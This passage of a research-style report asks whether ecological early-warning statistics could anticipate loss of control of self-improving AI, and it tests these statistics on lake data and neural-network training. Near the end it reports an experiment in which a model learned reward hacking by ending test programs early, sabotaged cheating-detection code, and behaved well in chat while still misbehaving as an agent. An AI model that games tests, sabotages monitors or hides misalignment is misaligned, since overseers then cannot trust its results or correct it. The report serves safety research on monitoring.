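These experiments worked in favourable settings, as some of the researchers acknowledge. Carpenter and colleagues write that they had created "ideal conditions" for detecting warnings, because the change was slow compared with the sampling and the algae's response, they took the same frequent measurements in both lakes, and the reference lake allowed them to check for outside influences. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter cautions that monitoring this intensively may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Historical records are a harder test because they usually lack a controlled cause and a matched reference.

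In every experiment, the researchers also knew the driver, the condition that was pushing the system towards its threshold. They chose the dilution factor, the number of bass or the amount of propeller damage, and knew which way the indicators should move. Nobody has identified a comparable driver for loss of control of AI; Burtsev's reproduction number describes only the growth of capability. The change also isn't necessarily slow, since it arrives in steps with each new model.

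The drone produced thousands of measurements at each level of damage. Self-improvement produces only one model per cycle before the next cycle begins, so frequent sampling is possible within a cycle but not across cycles.

A developer can partly supply a reference. An old model kept for comparison would reveal changes in the tests or the workload, much as Paul Lake would have revealed a hot summer. The developer could also run several small, sealed copies of its research process and degrade the safeguards in only some of them, as Dai and colleagues did when they worsened conditions for only some of their yeast. But it cannot keep a full-scale self-improvement process that goes through many cycles in a condition known to be safe. Without one, a monitor cannot directly measure how much variation from cycle to cycle is normal.

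## Natural ecosystem and climate records: missed shifts and false alarms

Early-warning signals have a poor record outside controlled experiments. Researchers have tested them on old monitoring data from lakes and seas by identifying when past changes happened and checking whether the usual statistics would have predicted them. These data are more like an AI developer's archive than the yeast and drone experiments are, and an analyst has to decide afterwards what counts as a shift.

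### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Burthe, Henrys and colleagues examined 126 records of plankton, fish and bird numbers from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 55 kinds of organism and ran for 39 years on average. They looked for turning points, where a long-term trend switched between rising, falling and flat. They counted a warning when variance or lag-1 autocorrelation began to rise significantly, or levelled off after a rise, and they counted the warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

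| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 16 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| False alarms | about 90 (53%) | about 72 (47%) |
| Missed turning points | about 64 (38%) | about 61 (40%) |

The percentages are shares of all cases with a warning or a turning point, so 53% is not the chance of a false alarm in a period without a turning point. Based on the counts, variance warned of about 20% of the turning points, and 15% of its warnings were correct. For autocorrelation, the figures were about 24% and 21%.

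Luck could explain most of that. The records contained 81 turning points in 4,926 years of data, or one every 61 years. If they were evenly spread, about 15% of randomly chosen dates would be followed by a turning point within ten years. This is only a rough benchmark, because all the turning points fell in 35 of the records. Burthe and colleagues also compared the timing of the warnings in those 35 records with randomly placed turning points, and found a significant link in two, about as many as luck alone would produce at the customary 5% level.

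The test was strict in one respect, because a population can stop growing without passing a threshold and the team did not try to separate lasting shifts from milder changes. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* by choosing five lakes in Europe and the United States where ecologists had documented sudden, lasting shifts and understood the likely causes. They analysed 16 series of measurements from before the shifts. Besides autocorrelation and standard deviation, they calculated skewness and the density ratio, which compares the strength of slow fluctuations with that of fast ones.

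The indicators moved in the expected direction in 36 of 64 cases, or 56%. At least one of the four did so in 14 of the 16 series, but about 15 would be expected if each indicator independently had a 50% chance of doing so. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five series, about as many as expected if the two were unrelated. Gsell and colleagues also compared each real series with 200 simulated stable ones and repeated the analysis with many window lengths. Only three of the 64 trends stood out from the simulations at more than half of the window lengths, and 32 never did.

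Scheffer, whose 2009 review had popularised the signals, did not dispute the finding. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that nobody can predict a shift because chance plays a part in every one, but that researchers can still measure whether a system is losing vitality. His group therefore now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. This claim is more modest but also harder to test. If an indicator falls and no shift follows, that is not a false alarm, because no shift was forecast. But a developer deciding whether to halt a training run still needs to know how often such a fall precedes a shift.

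All of Gsell's lakes had shifted, so the study could not measure how often the indicators give a false alarm in a lake that does not shift. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) sorted plankton records from nine lakes into 44 series that led up to a critical transition, meaning a shift at a fold, and 242 that did not. They then estimated how often each method classified a series correctly.

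The most successful method combined several kinds of plankton and compared each new value with all the data so far. It was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data. The 95% credible intervals, 38–77% and 47–87%, both include the 50% expected from a coin toss. The standard sliding-window method, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. The indicator with the best balance of errors measured autocorrelation across several kinds of plankton at once. In monthly data, it caught 62% of the approaching transitions and raised false alarms in 51% of the other series. Even these figures overstate performance, because for each method O'Brien and colleagues chose the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that did shift.

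### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Many earlier tests on historical data started from a famous collapse and searched the preceding record for a signal. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings's second paper of 2012, compares this with an error in a California criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. Even if any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, several people among millions may match, and the figure can't be used to identify which of them is guilty.

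A chance collapse is similarly unlikely in any one stable ecosystem, but someone who searches history for collapses will find the few that happened. Boettiger and Hastings's simulations of chance shifts, described earlier, show that this selection can bias the indicators. Conditions never changed, but 266 of 1,000 populations happened to fall below the critical size and died out. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in their records up to that point.

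These do not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the forecast each population still strongly tended to return to its normal size, and most populations in the same position would have recovered. The chance excursions are also fast, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* points out that any warning they give, and any response to it, would have to be equally fast.

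Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold to each of the 266 records. The estimated rate of approach did not differ from zero in any of them, so this model-based test raised no false alarms. A random excursion is less likely to produce the specific pattern this test detects than to produce a general rise in variance. They caution that the method may still be affected by the selection error, and that only replicated experiments avoid it entirely.

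Gsell and colleagues studied only lakes that had shifted, which should make the indicators look better than they are, yet the indicators still did little better than chance. A developer that searched its archive for statistical signs preceding known incidents would need to run the same search on comparable models that had no incident.

### What an alarm is worth when shifts are rare

In the first of their 2012 papers, Boettiger and Hastings plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. They object to the habit of first fixing the false-alarm rate at 5%, because this treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. In their simulations, catching 90% of collapses results in the following false-alarm rates.

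| Data behind the simulations | Trend in variance | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% |

For the simulated population, comparing models was far better when the limit on false alarms was 5%, but slightly worse at this setting. The best method can therefore depend on whether the user would rather miss a shift or raise a false alarm.

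When shifts are rare, even a fairly accurate indicator can give mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 self-improvement cycles. Suppose 5% of series are heading for a shift, and an indicator catches 80% of them while raising false alarms in 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 series, it gives 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms are right. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only 10 of the 770 series without one, or 1.3%, are heading for a shift.

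Multiplying the odds of a shift by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate gives the same result more quickly. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 80/20 = 4, so an alarm raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. On monthly data, the ratio for the best-balanced lake indicator is 62/51, or about 1.2, so an alarm from it would raise the probability of a shift from 5% to 6%.

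An alarm that is right one time in six can still be worth acting on. If a shift does ten times as much harm as a pause, and a pause always prevents it, then pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a shift exceeds 10%. An alarm that raises the probability to 17% therefore justifies a pause, but one that raises it only to 6% does not.

A common remedy is to combine several indicators. If two indicators each caught 80% of shifts with a 20% false alarm rate, and erred independently, a monitor that required both to sound would catch 64% of shifts with a 4% false alarm rate. In the example above, 46% of its alarms would be right. But indicators calculated from the same series do not err independently. In Gsell's lakes, the density ratio rose in the same ten series as autocorrelation, so it added nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found that composite scores, which add up several indicators,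 were fairly reliable on series without a transition but caught only about half of the real transitions.

Choosing indicators after the fact can also mislead. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* applied several methods to monitoring data from before a major shift in the central Baltic Sea. Some gave clear warnings and others gave weak ones or none, and the paper recommends using several methods together. However, if an analyst tries ten independent indicators on a stable system, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gives a warning. A monitor that combines indicators therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how many must agree, and a measured false-alarm rate for that rule.

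### Why the indicators fail in the field

Field records are short. The series that O'Brien and colleagues analysed had a median length of 17 years, which gives 17 yearly values or about 200 monthly ones. By the earlier calculation, the monthly series are long enough to detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 only if the normal level is known. Monthly samples are also far apart for plankton, which can reproduce within days. Gsell and colleagues found low and sometimes negative autocorrelation, and suspect that the sampling was too infrequent to follow the populations' natural cycles. They found no link between the sampling interval and an indicator's success, though with 16 series they could have detected only a strong link.

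Noise is a second cause. In 2012 the ecologists Charles Perretti and Stephan Munch showed that the usual indicators fail in simulations with as much noise as real ecological data contain. The damage is worse when successive shocks resemble each other, as they do when a warm year tends to follow a warm year. If φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one interval, and ρ is the correlation between successive shocks, then

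measured autocorrelation = (φ + ρ) / (1 + φρ)

When shocks are independent (ρ = 0), a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the measured autocorrelation by the same amount. When ρ = 0.8, the same loss of stability raises it only from 0.93 to 0.96. Correlated shocks can also cause a false alarm. If φ stays at 0.5 and ρ rises from 0 to 0.4, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the system recovers as quickly as before. Shocks to successive AI models are probably correlated too, because the models share much of their training data and code.

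*Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* (2022) proposes fitting an equation for the system's motion to each window of data and using it to estimate the drift slope, which measures how strongly the system pulls back toward its stable state per unit of displacement. This estimate was more reliable under correlated noise than the common indicators. It also has a fixed reference point, because the slope reaches zero when the stable state disappears. The method still depends on the fitted equation being roughly right.

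Sometimes researchers watch the wrong variable. O'Brien and colleagues found that the plant and animal plankton of the same lake could change differently, one through a critical transition and the other through a simple step change. Gsell and colleagues concluded that researchers must know what drives a shift before they can choose what to measure, but even their own well-informed choices gave contradictory signals.

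In the most recent work on this problem, *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that fall into step once they influence one another strongly enough. Observing three to five well-chosen oscillators gave nearly as good a warning as observing all of them, if the statistic was also well chosen. The variance of each oscillator's position around its steady rotation gave a strong warning, but the variance of the group's overall synchrony gave a weak one. To choose the best oscillators, however, Kato and Masuda first had to observe the whole network, ideally when it was already close to the transition. A developer has not yet seen such a transition, so it could not choose its measurements this way.

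In other cases there was no fold to detect. O'Brien and colleagues looked for an abrupt change over time, a matching jump in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients, two distinct states, and signs that the system returned by a different path. Of 18 combinations (plant and animal plankton in nine lakes), only four qualified as critical transitions. The researchers call this classification a best guess, because the return path is visible only if conditions partly reverse. But if most regime shifts in lakes have other causes, better statistics for detecting slowing down will not catch them.

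An approaching transition can produce the opposite of the usual signal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models of "critical speeding up", in which recovery becomes faster and both variance and autocorrelation fall. This can happen when worsening conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, so that recovery is faster but resilience is lower, as Dai and colleagues had described. Several indicators in Gsell's lakes moved in the opposite direction from the standard prediction. Critical speeding up is one possible reason, although chance would also produce such cases.

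The last major cause is the choices analysts make. They must decide how to remove trends and seasonal cycles, how long a window to use and how to fill gaps, usually with little guidance from theory. O'Brien and colleagues tried 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasonal cycles, and no combination was best for every type of indicator. Trying several combinations and keeping one that gives a signal raises the false-alarm rate, just as trying several indicators does.

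Filling gaps in a record can itself create a signal. When an analyst fills in values along a straight line between two measurements, each one resembles its neighbours, and Boettiger and Hastings warn that this adds artificial autocorrelation. Burthe and colleagues had to interpolate 85 of their 126 records to get evenly spaced values. If gaps become more common later in a record, autocorrelation will appear to rise even in a stable system. A developer can limit these problems by choosing its method before looking at the data, and by reporting results for a range of windows, as Gsell and colleagues did.

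### Warnings that leave too little time

*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) uses a fishery model to examine whether warnings come early enough for managers to act. Either angling or shoreline development can push the modelled fishery into a regime shift. Managers can cut angling quickly, so they can still prevent the shift after it has started. Restoring the shoreline is slow, so it has to start well before the shift to succeed. But the warning indicators rose strongly only once the shift was under way, which was often too late.

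The study therefore recommends that researchers define critical levels for indicators instead of looking for a rise in them. A rise shows that something has changed, but with a critical level managers could also judge how close they are to the threshold. The drift slope is a candidate because its critical level is zero, though a noisy estimate could cross zero too early or too late.

In *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, Contamin and Ellison (2009) calculated that lake managers would need at least 20 years' warning from an indicator to bring the probability of a regime shift below 5%, even if they could respond rapidly and intensively. The required lead time grows exponentially as the response becomes slower or weaker.

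Gsell and colleagues estimated lead times by removing the last year of data, then the last two, and so on, and checking whether the trend remained. In 14 of the 16 series, at least one indicator would have pointed to a loss of stability between one and more than ten years before the shift. In 17 cases, however, the indicator was already rising in the shortest series they tried, which covered three years. Managers can't use an indicator that rises throughout the record to decide when to act.

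An AI developer may be able to respond faster than a lake manager. Rejecting a new model takes effect at once, as a ban on angling does. Removing faulty AI-written code from tools that every team uses, or training more human reviewers, is slower, more like restoring a shoreline. If the only workable response is slow, an alarm that sounds after the shift has begun will come too late.

### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

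The most prominent recent dispute about early-warning signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen predicted that it would collapse around 2057 if greenhouse-gas emissions continued, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. Because continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, they used North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute, and found that both variance and autocorrelation had risen.

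To get from a rise to a date, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that its margin was shrinking at a steady pace. Near a fold, the recovery rate *k* is proportional to the square root of the margin, so *k*² falls in a straight line, which an analyst can extend to zero. If *k* has fallen from *k*₀ to *k*₁ over *T* years, then

years left = *T* · *k*₁² / (*k*₀² − *k*₁²)

A simplified version of the calculation shows how sensitive the answer is to the recovery rate. If the rate has fallen over the past 100 years to 80% of what it was, about 180 years remain. At 70%, 96 years remain, at 90%, 426 years, and at 99%, about 4,900 years. An estimate of 80% with an error of ten percentage points either way therefore leaves the date very uncertain, and short climate records can easily produce errors of that size.

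In a 2024 critique, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that nobody knows whether the margin will keep shrinking steadily, or whether the circulation follows the simple fold equation. It is also unclear how well temperatures in one patch of ocean represent the whole circulation. Ships took few temperature measurements in the 19th century, and the compilers of the data sets filled the gaps with statistical methods, which can alter variance and autocorrelation over time even if the ocean does not change. When the team repeated the prediction with different data sets and different substitutes for the circulation, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

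According to the critique, the historical data cannot be used to predict when the circulation would tip, even if a tipping point lies ahead. This does not mean that the circulation is safe. The Ditlevsens' confidence interval covers random error within their model, but not the possibility that the model or the substitute measurement is wrong. A developer that extrapolated a trend in its models' behaviour to predict the date of loss of control would face the same objections with far fewer data points, and its tests would change from one model to the next.

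### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Some researchers train a neural network to detect approaching transitions instead of choosing indicators by hand. They train it on thousands of simulated time series, some approaching a transition and some not. In principle, the network can learn patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, and simulation makes up for the shortage of real examples.

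O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of one such classifier, EWSNet, on their lake records. One version was trained on data rescaled to a common range, and the other on data that had not been rescaled. The last column of the table applies the earlier odds calculation, assuming that 5% of series are approaching a transition.

| Version and data | Hits | False alarms | Chance of a transition after an alarm |
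|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 5.7% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 4.7% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 2.7% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 12% |

The version with the 92% hit rate also raised the alarm in 80% of the series without a critical transition. O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in it where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary intervention. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a transition from 5% to about 2%, but only one in five series without a transition produced no alarm. With the scaled version on monthly data, an alarm lowers the estimated probability of a transition. The scaled version did best on yearly data, but there it missed more than nine transitions in ten.

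The test was not entirely fair to EWSNet, whose developers recommend further training on data that resemble the system being monitored. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to know whether the classifier works generically, and because suitable training data were hard to produce for each lake. They also ask whether a manager with a model good enough to produce such data would learn more from the model itself. AI developers have no such model of self-improvement, so they could not yet simulate realistic training data.

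A newer classifier was trained to recognise a different sign, flickering, in which noise makes a system jump back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained the network on 2,000 simulated series with flickering and 2,000 without, each at least 5,000 steps long. They then tested it on six simulated systems it had not seen, running each 300 times with flickering and 300 times without.

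The series without flickering made the test demanding because their noise temporarily increased. Variance therefore rose in both groups, and in most of the systems it separated them no better than chance, with a probability of superiority (the measure used in the drone study) near 0.5. The classifier did much better in all six systems. This is a real advance against a common cause of false alarms, temporary increases in noise, although all six systems were simple and had a single variable.

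There is much less evidence from real data. The classifier gave a warning in three of five records. Two were the body temperatures of dormice about to hibernate, and the third was a sediment record of the drying of East Africa several thousand years ago. It missed flickering in two other dormice. With only five cases, a hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. All five records led up to a known transition, so they provide no false-alarm rate and are open to the selection error. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also interpolated the records to a standard length, which can add autocorrelation. In their June 2026 review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes still list prospective testing, on forecasts made before the outcome is known, as a critical challenge for the field.

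Waiting for flickering would also be dangerous in self-improvement, because it appears only after a system has already entered the new state and come back. A dormouse can cool down and warm up again several times before it hibernates, but a self-improving system may not come back the first time it enters a state that people cannot reverse.

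## Experiments on neural networks during training

Neural-network training is the easiest AI setting for testing early-warning methods. A network begins with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, a training program adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. A small network can go through tens of thousands of steps in minutes, and researchers can record almost any quantity during the run. They can repeat the run with another random seed, change a single setting to create a control group, and identify afterwards the step at which the behaviour changed.

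Most of the tests concern grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to solve new ones. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The networks trained on a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs and answered these correctly after about 500 steps. Their accuracy on the other pairs stayed near chance for thousands of steps, then jumped to almost 100%, on average at step 14,360. Although this change is welcome, it is lasting and cannot be predicted from the training accuracy, which is already perfect.

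Emergent misalignment is closer to the danger a developer would want to detect. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Losses that move together

In 2026 Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proposed a warning method and tried it on both kinds of change. They start from the idea that a new skill affects many examples at once. The losses on those examples should therefore begin to fluctuate together before the average loss visibly falls. The calculation has four steps:

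1. Choose a probe set, a fixed collection of examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, compute the network's loss on each example.
3. Within a sliding window of recent measurements, calculate the covariance of every pair of losses, which is large when the two rise and fall together.
4. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix and calculate their variance.

Each eigenvalue gives the strength of one independent pattern of joint fluctuation. If all the losses fluctuate independently and equally strongly, the eigenvalues are equal and their variance is zero. If many losses move together, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest and the variance is large. Hennick and Corlouer call this variance the spectral heat capacity. They also calculate the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ stands for the eigenvalues, to estimate how many patterns account for most of the fluctuation.

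In a simple case with *n* examples, where each loss has variance 1 and every pair of losses has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the eigenvalues is (*n* − 1)ρ². For 100 examples, this gives the following values.

| Correlation between losses | Largest eigenvalue | Variance of eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 24.8 | 3.9 |

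The method also indicates what is changing, because the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue identifies the examples that move together. Hennick and Corlouer prove that critical slowing down lets the spectral heat capacity give early warning of second-order transitions.

Chance and ordinary training progress can also raise this statistic. With a window of 50 measurements and 100 independent losses, chance alone produces an eigenvalue variance of about 100/50 = 2, twice the effect of a true correlation of 0.1. If every loss also falls steadily by two standard deviations over the window while otherwise fluctuating independently, the variance is about 11, even though no abrupt change is coming. A reader of the accompanying post, *Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, raised this problem in a comment, asking whether one eigenvalue would also come to dominate when a model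 learns a skill gradually. Removing the trend first would help, but it could also remove part of the signal.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. Deep linear networks are simple enough for mathematicians to analyse their training exactly. Induction heads are the parts of a language model that learn to continue a repeated pattern. According to the post, the method gave early warning in all four settings with essentially no tuning.

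However, in almost all the tests, the researchers located a transition they already knew about and then checked where the statistic had spiked. Without similar runs in which no transition occurred, the results give no false-alarm rate, and they are open to the same selection problem as studies of lakes that had already collapsed.

### What a probe set can miss

According to the post, a badly chosen probe set can miss a change entirely. A small random sample of examples captures most of what a network does in the standard toy tasks, but not most of what a large language model does, so someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to watch.

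If a new fault affects 1% of a model's possible prompts, a probe set of 100 random prompts has a 74% chance of containing fewer than two affected ones, which leaves no pair whose losses could move together. A random sample of 1,600 prompts would include about 16 affected ones, but chance correlations would hide their effect. Even if the affected prompts' losses had a correlation of 0.5, they would add less than 0.04 to the variance of the eigenvalues, while chance would add about 32 with a window of 50 measurements.

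A developer would therefore have to choose prompts likely to reveal a particular fault. To watch for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, the same reader suggests prompts about blackmail, goal-seeking and awareness of being tested. But the reader also asks how anyone could know that such a selection is representative. The prompts would cover only the dangers the developer had thought of.

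### Lead times before grokking

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of training steps matters and needs no probe set. The program takes a step on one batch of examples and then a step on another, returns to the starting point, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. It then divides the distance between the two resulting sets of weights by the product of the two step lengths. The distance is zero where the loss slopes evenly and large where the slope changes quickly from place to place. Xu's alarm requires the defect to exceed both ten times its starting value and a fixed floor of 20.

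Twelve of 13 runs grokked on SCAN, a task in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of these, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never came in the twelfth. On a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu's run-by-run results show the alarm coming before grokking in all 15, although the paper gives the number as 14 elsewhere.

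These lead times are long but do not help much in predicting when the change will come. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. Xu reports a very close relationship between lead time and the step at which a network groks (*R*² = 0.99 on SCAN), but much of this is because lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step. All the SCAN alarms came within the first 3,000 steps, while grokking took up to 115,000 steps, so in the slow runs the lead time nearly equals the grokking step.

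The lead time also depends on how one dates the change. For bracket runs at one learning rate, it averaged about 4,700 steps when Xu dated grokking by 98% accuracy in three successive evaluations, but was 800 steps when Xu used the first evaluation with 95% accuracy.

Truong and colleagues tracked a different quantity, the normalised spectral entropy of the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity of the last internal layer on 512 training examples, calculated the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, and expressed each as a share *p* of the total. With *d* dimensions (128 in their networks), the entropy is

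*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *d*

The measure equals 1 when the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. During training, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 at grokking. In all ten runs, a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps preceded grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps.

The paper also reports a mean warning of 12,370 steps, which comes from a formula for the time remaining:

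steps left ≈ 245,000 × (*H* − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, for example, the formula predicts that the network will grok in about 4,700 more steps. The 12,370 steps are how long before grokking, on average, the error of such forecasts first fell below 20%. Nobody could calculate that error until the network had grokked. During a run, the 95% prediction interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction.

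A forecast that ignored the network could also have been this accurate in many runs. The paper lists the grokking times of five runs, and three of them lie between steps 11,300 and 12,300. Someone who knew the usual time could have predicted step 12,000 from the start and been within 20% in those three runs.

The 0.609 in the formula is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so it would make a poor alarm threshold. In three of the five listed runs, the entropy was still above 0.609 when the network grokked. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the rapid fall in entropy came before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the networks grokking too soon for the fall to show up in a 1,000-step window.

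### Networks that never grok

Weight decay steadily pulls a network's weights towards zero and encourages grokking. Xu trained six controls without it and reports no false positives, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. The alarm may still have gone off in some of them. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. This exceeds the tenfold increase that the alarm requires, so only the fixed floor could have prevented false alarms there.

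Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, on a smaller version of their addition task. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in the networks that grokked. The perceptron still failed on new pairs after 80,000 steps, so an alarm triggered by the drop in entropy would have been false.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Yang attaches to the network a small program for sorting the network's internal states into clusters. At first all the cluster centres coincide. They can separate once the program's precision β, which describes how narrow the clusters are, exceeds a critical value β<sub>c</sub>. This critical value is one divided by the largest variance of the internal states in any direction. The indicator is the ratio β/β<sub>c</sub>, and a value above 1 means that the arrangement with all the centres together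 has become unstable.

In all 15 of Yang's main grokking runs, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps. Twelve of the networks later grokked. The other three, which had no weight decay, did not grok within 50,000 steps, although the ratio ended higher in them than in any network that grokked. As an alarm, the crossing would have had a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so it would not have helped predict whether a network would grok.

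Yang interprets the crossing as the point when grokking becomes possible and finds that weight decay largely determines how long grokking then takes. Cutting weight decay by a factor of ten lengthened the average time to grokking from 8,900 steps to about 147,000. Detecting instability may therefore help little in predicting when, or whether, the system will leave its present state.

Experiments that interfere with these quantities suggest why the signals also appear in networks that never grok. When Xu suppressed the part of the training steps associated with the defect, grokking came later or not at all on every task. Truong and colleagues kept the entropy from falling by mixing the network's internal activity across examples, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. Both results suggest that the signals reflect something grokking requires. A network can meet that requirement and still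 not grok because it lacks another, so these results are a better reason to expect few misses than few false alarms.

### Loss spikes with a measured false-alarm rate

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) measured false alarms for a different event, a sudden spike in the training loss. They trained small networks on modular addition for 8,000 steps each. They chose the alarm thresholds on 16 runs, allowing at most two false alarms per 10,000 steps, then tested those thresholds unchanged on 16 new runs. A warning counted as correct if it came within 500 steps before a spike. The table shows some of the 21 statistics they compared.

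| Statistic | Recorded quantity | Spikes with a warning | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive residuals | Overall size of the weights | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent value | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Dimension estimate | Loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Largest attention score | Internal activity | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

Roughness compares the step-to-step changes in the loss with its overall variation, and is closely related to the lag-1 autocorrelation used to detect critical slowing down. The dimension estimate, the paper's main subject, measures how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent movement of the loss. The lowest recent loss predicted the spikes as well as any of these statistics, so they could be anticipated without a theory of lost stability.

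The 16 test runs lasted 128,000 steps in total, so a false-alarm rate of 2.44 per 10,000 steps means at most about 31 false alarms, alongside 23 correct warnings. At least four in ten alarms were correct, a much higher share than in the lake records, partly because spikes were frequent, averaging more than one per run.

Karlov and Kravatskiy also tested how quickly a monitor detects a change that has already happened. At a fixed step, they froze some layers of a small image classifier, removed some of its weights or reduced its learning rate. They compared the dimension estimate with a much simpler statistic, the average change in the size of the weights from one step to the next. Each detected all but one of the strong interventions without a false alarm, but the simpler statistic took half as long to detect them. When the interventions came at varying times, the simpler statistic detected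 every one without a false alarm, while the dimension estimate missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs.

The thresholds did not always work on other networks. The researchers fitted detectors on one network that recognised handwritten digits, then applied them unchanged in ten settings. The dimension estimate detected 26 of 87 interventions and raised alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs. A measure based on the standard deviation after removing the trend detected 85 of the 87 but raised alarms in 9 of the 58 comparison runs, a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

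### Misalignment learned through reward hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a language model became broadly misaligned while learning to cheat. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training process, which they chose because cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to end the test program early so that every test appeared to pass.

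The model's scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply when it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it in the behaviours they measured. When the researchers later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

Cheating and the wider misalignment rose together, and the study reported no quantity that changed beforehand. It was not designed to look for slower recovery or rising variance, so it does not rule out an earlier signal. But the rate of cheating could allow fast detection. The earlier formula implies that a CUSUM needs only about 220 episodes to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, and this kind of training produces many thousands. The developer would have to recognise the cheating, which is harder when the trick is new.

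Even an exact count of cheating would not reliably measure misalignment. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model kept cheating but most of the wider misalignment disappeared, so an alarm based on cheating would have been largely false. Monitoring can also miss misalignment. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a probe set of chat questions would have wrongly indicated that the problem was solved.

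### From training steps to successive models

These methods need far more observations than a sequence of models provides. Karlov and Kravatskiy calculated their loss-spike statistics from windows of 500 steps. Anthropic's longest series has only nine models, so with 100 probe examples, at most eight eigenvalues can differ from zero. Chance alone would then give the eigenvalues as much variance as a true correlation of about 0.35 between every pair of losses.

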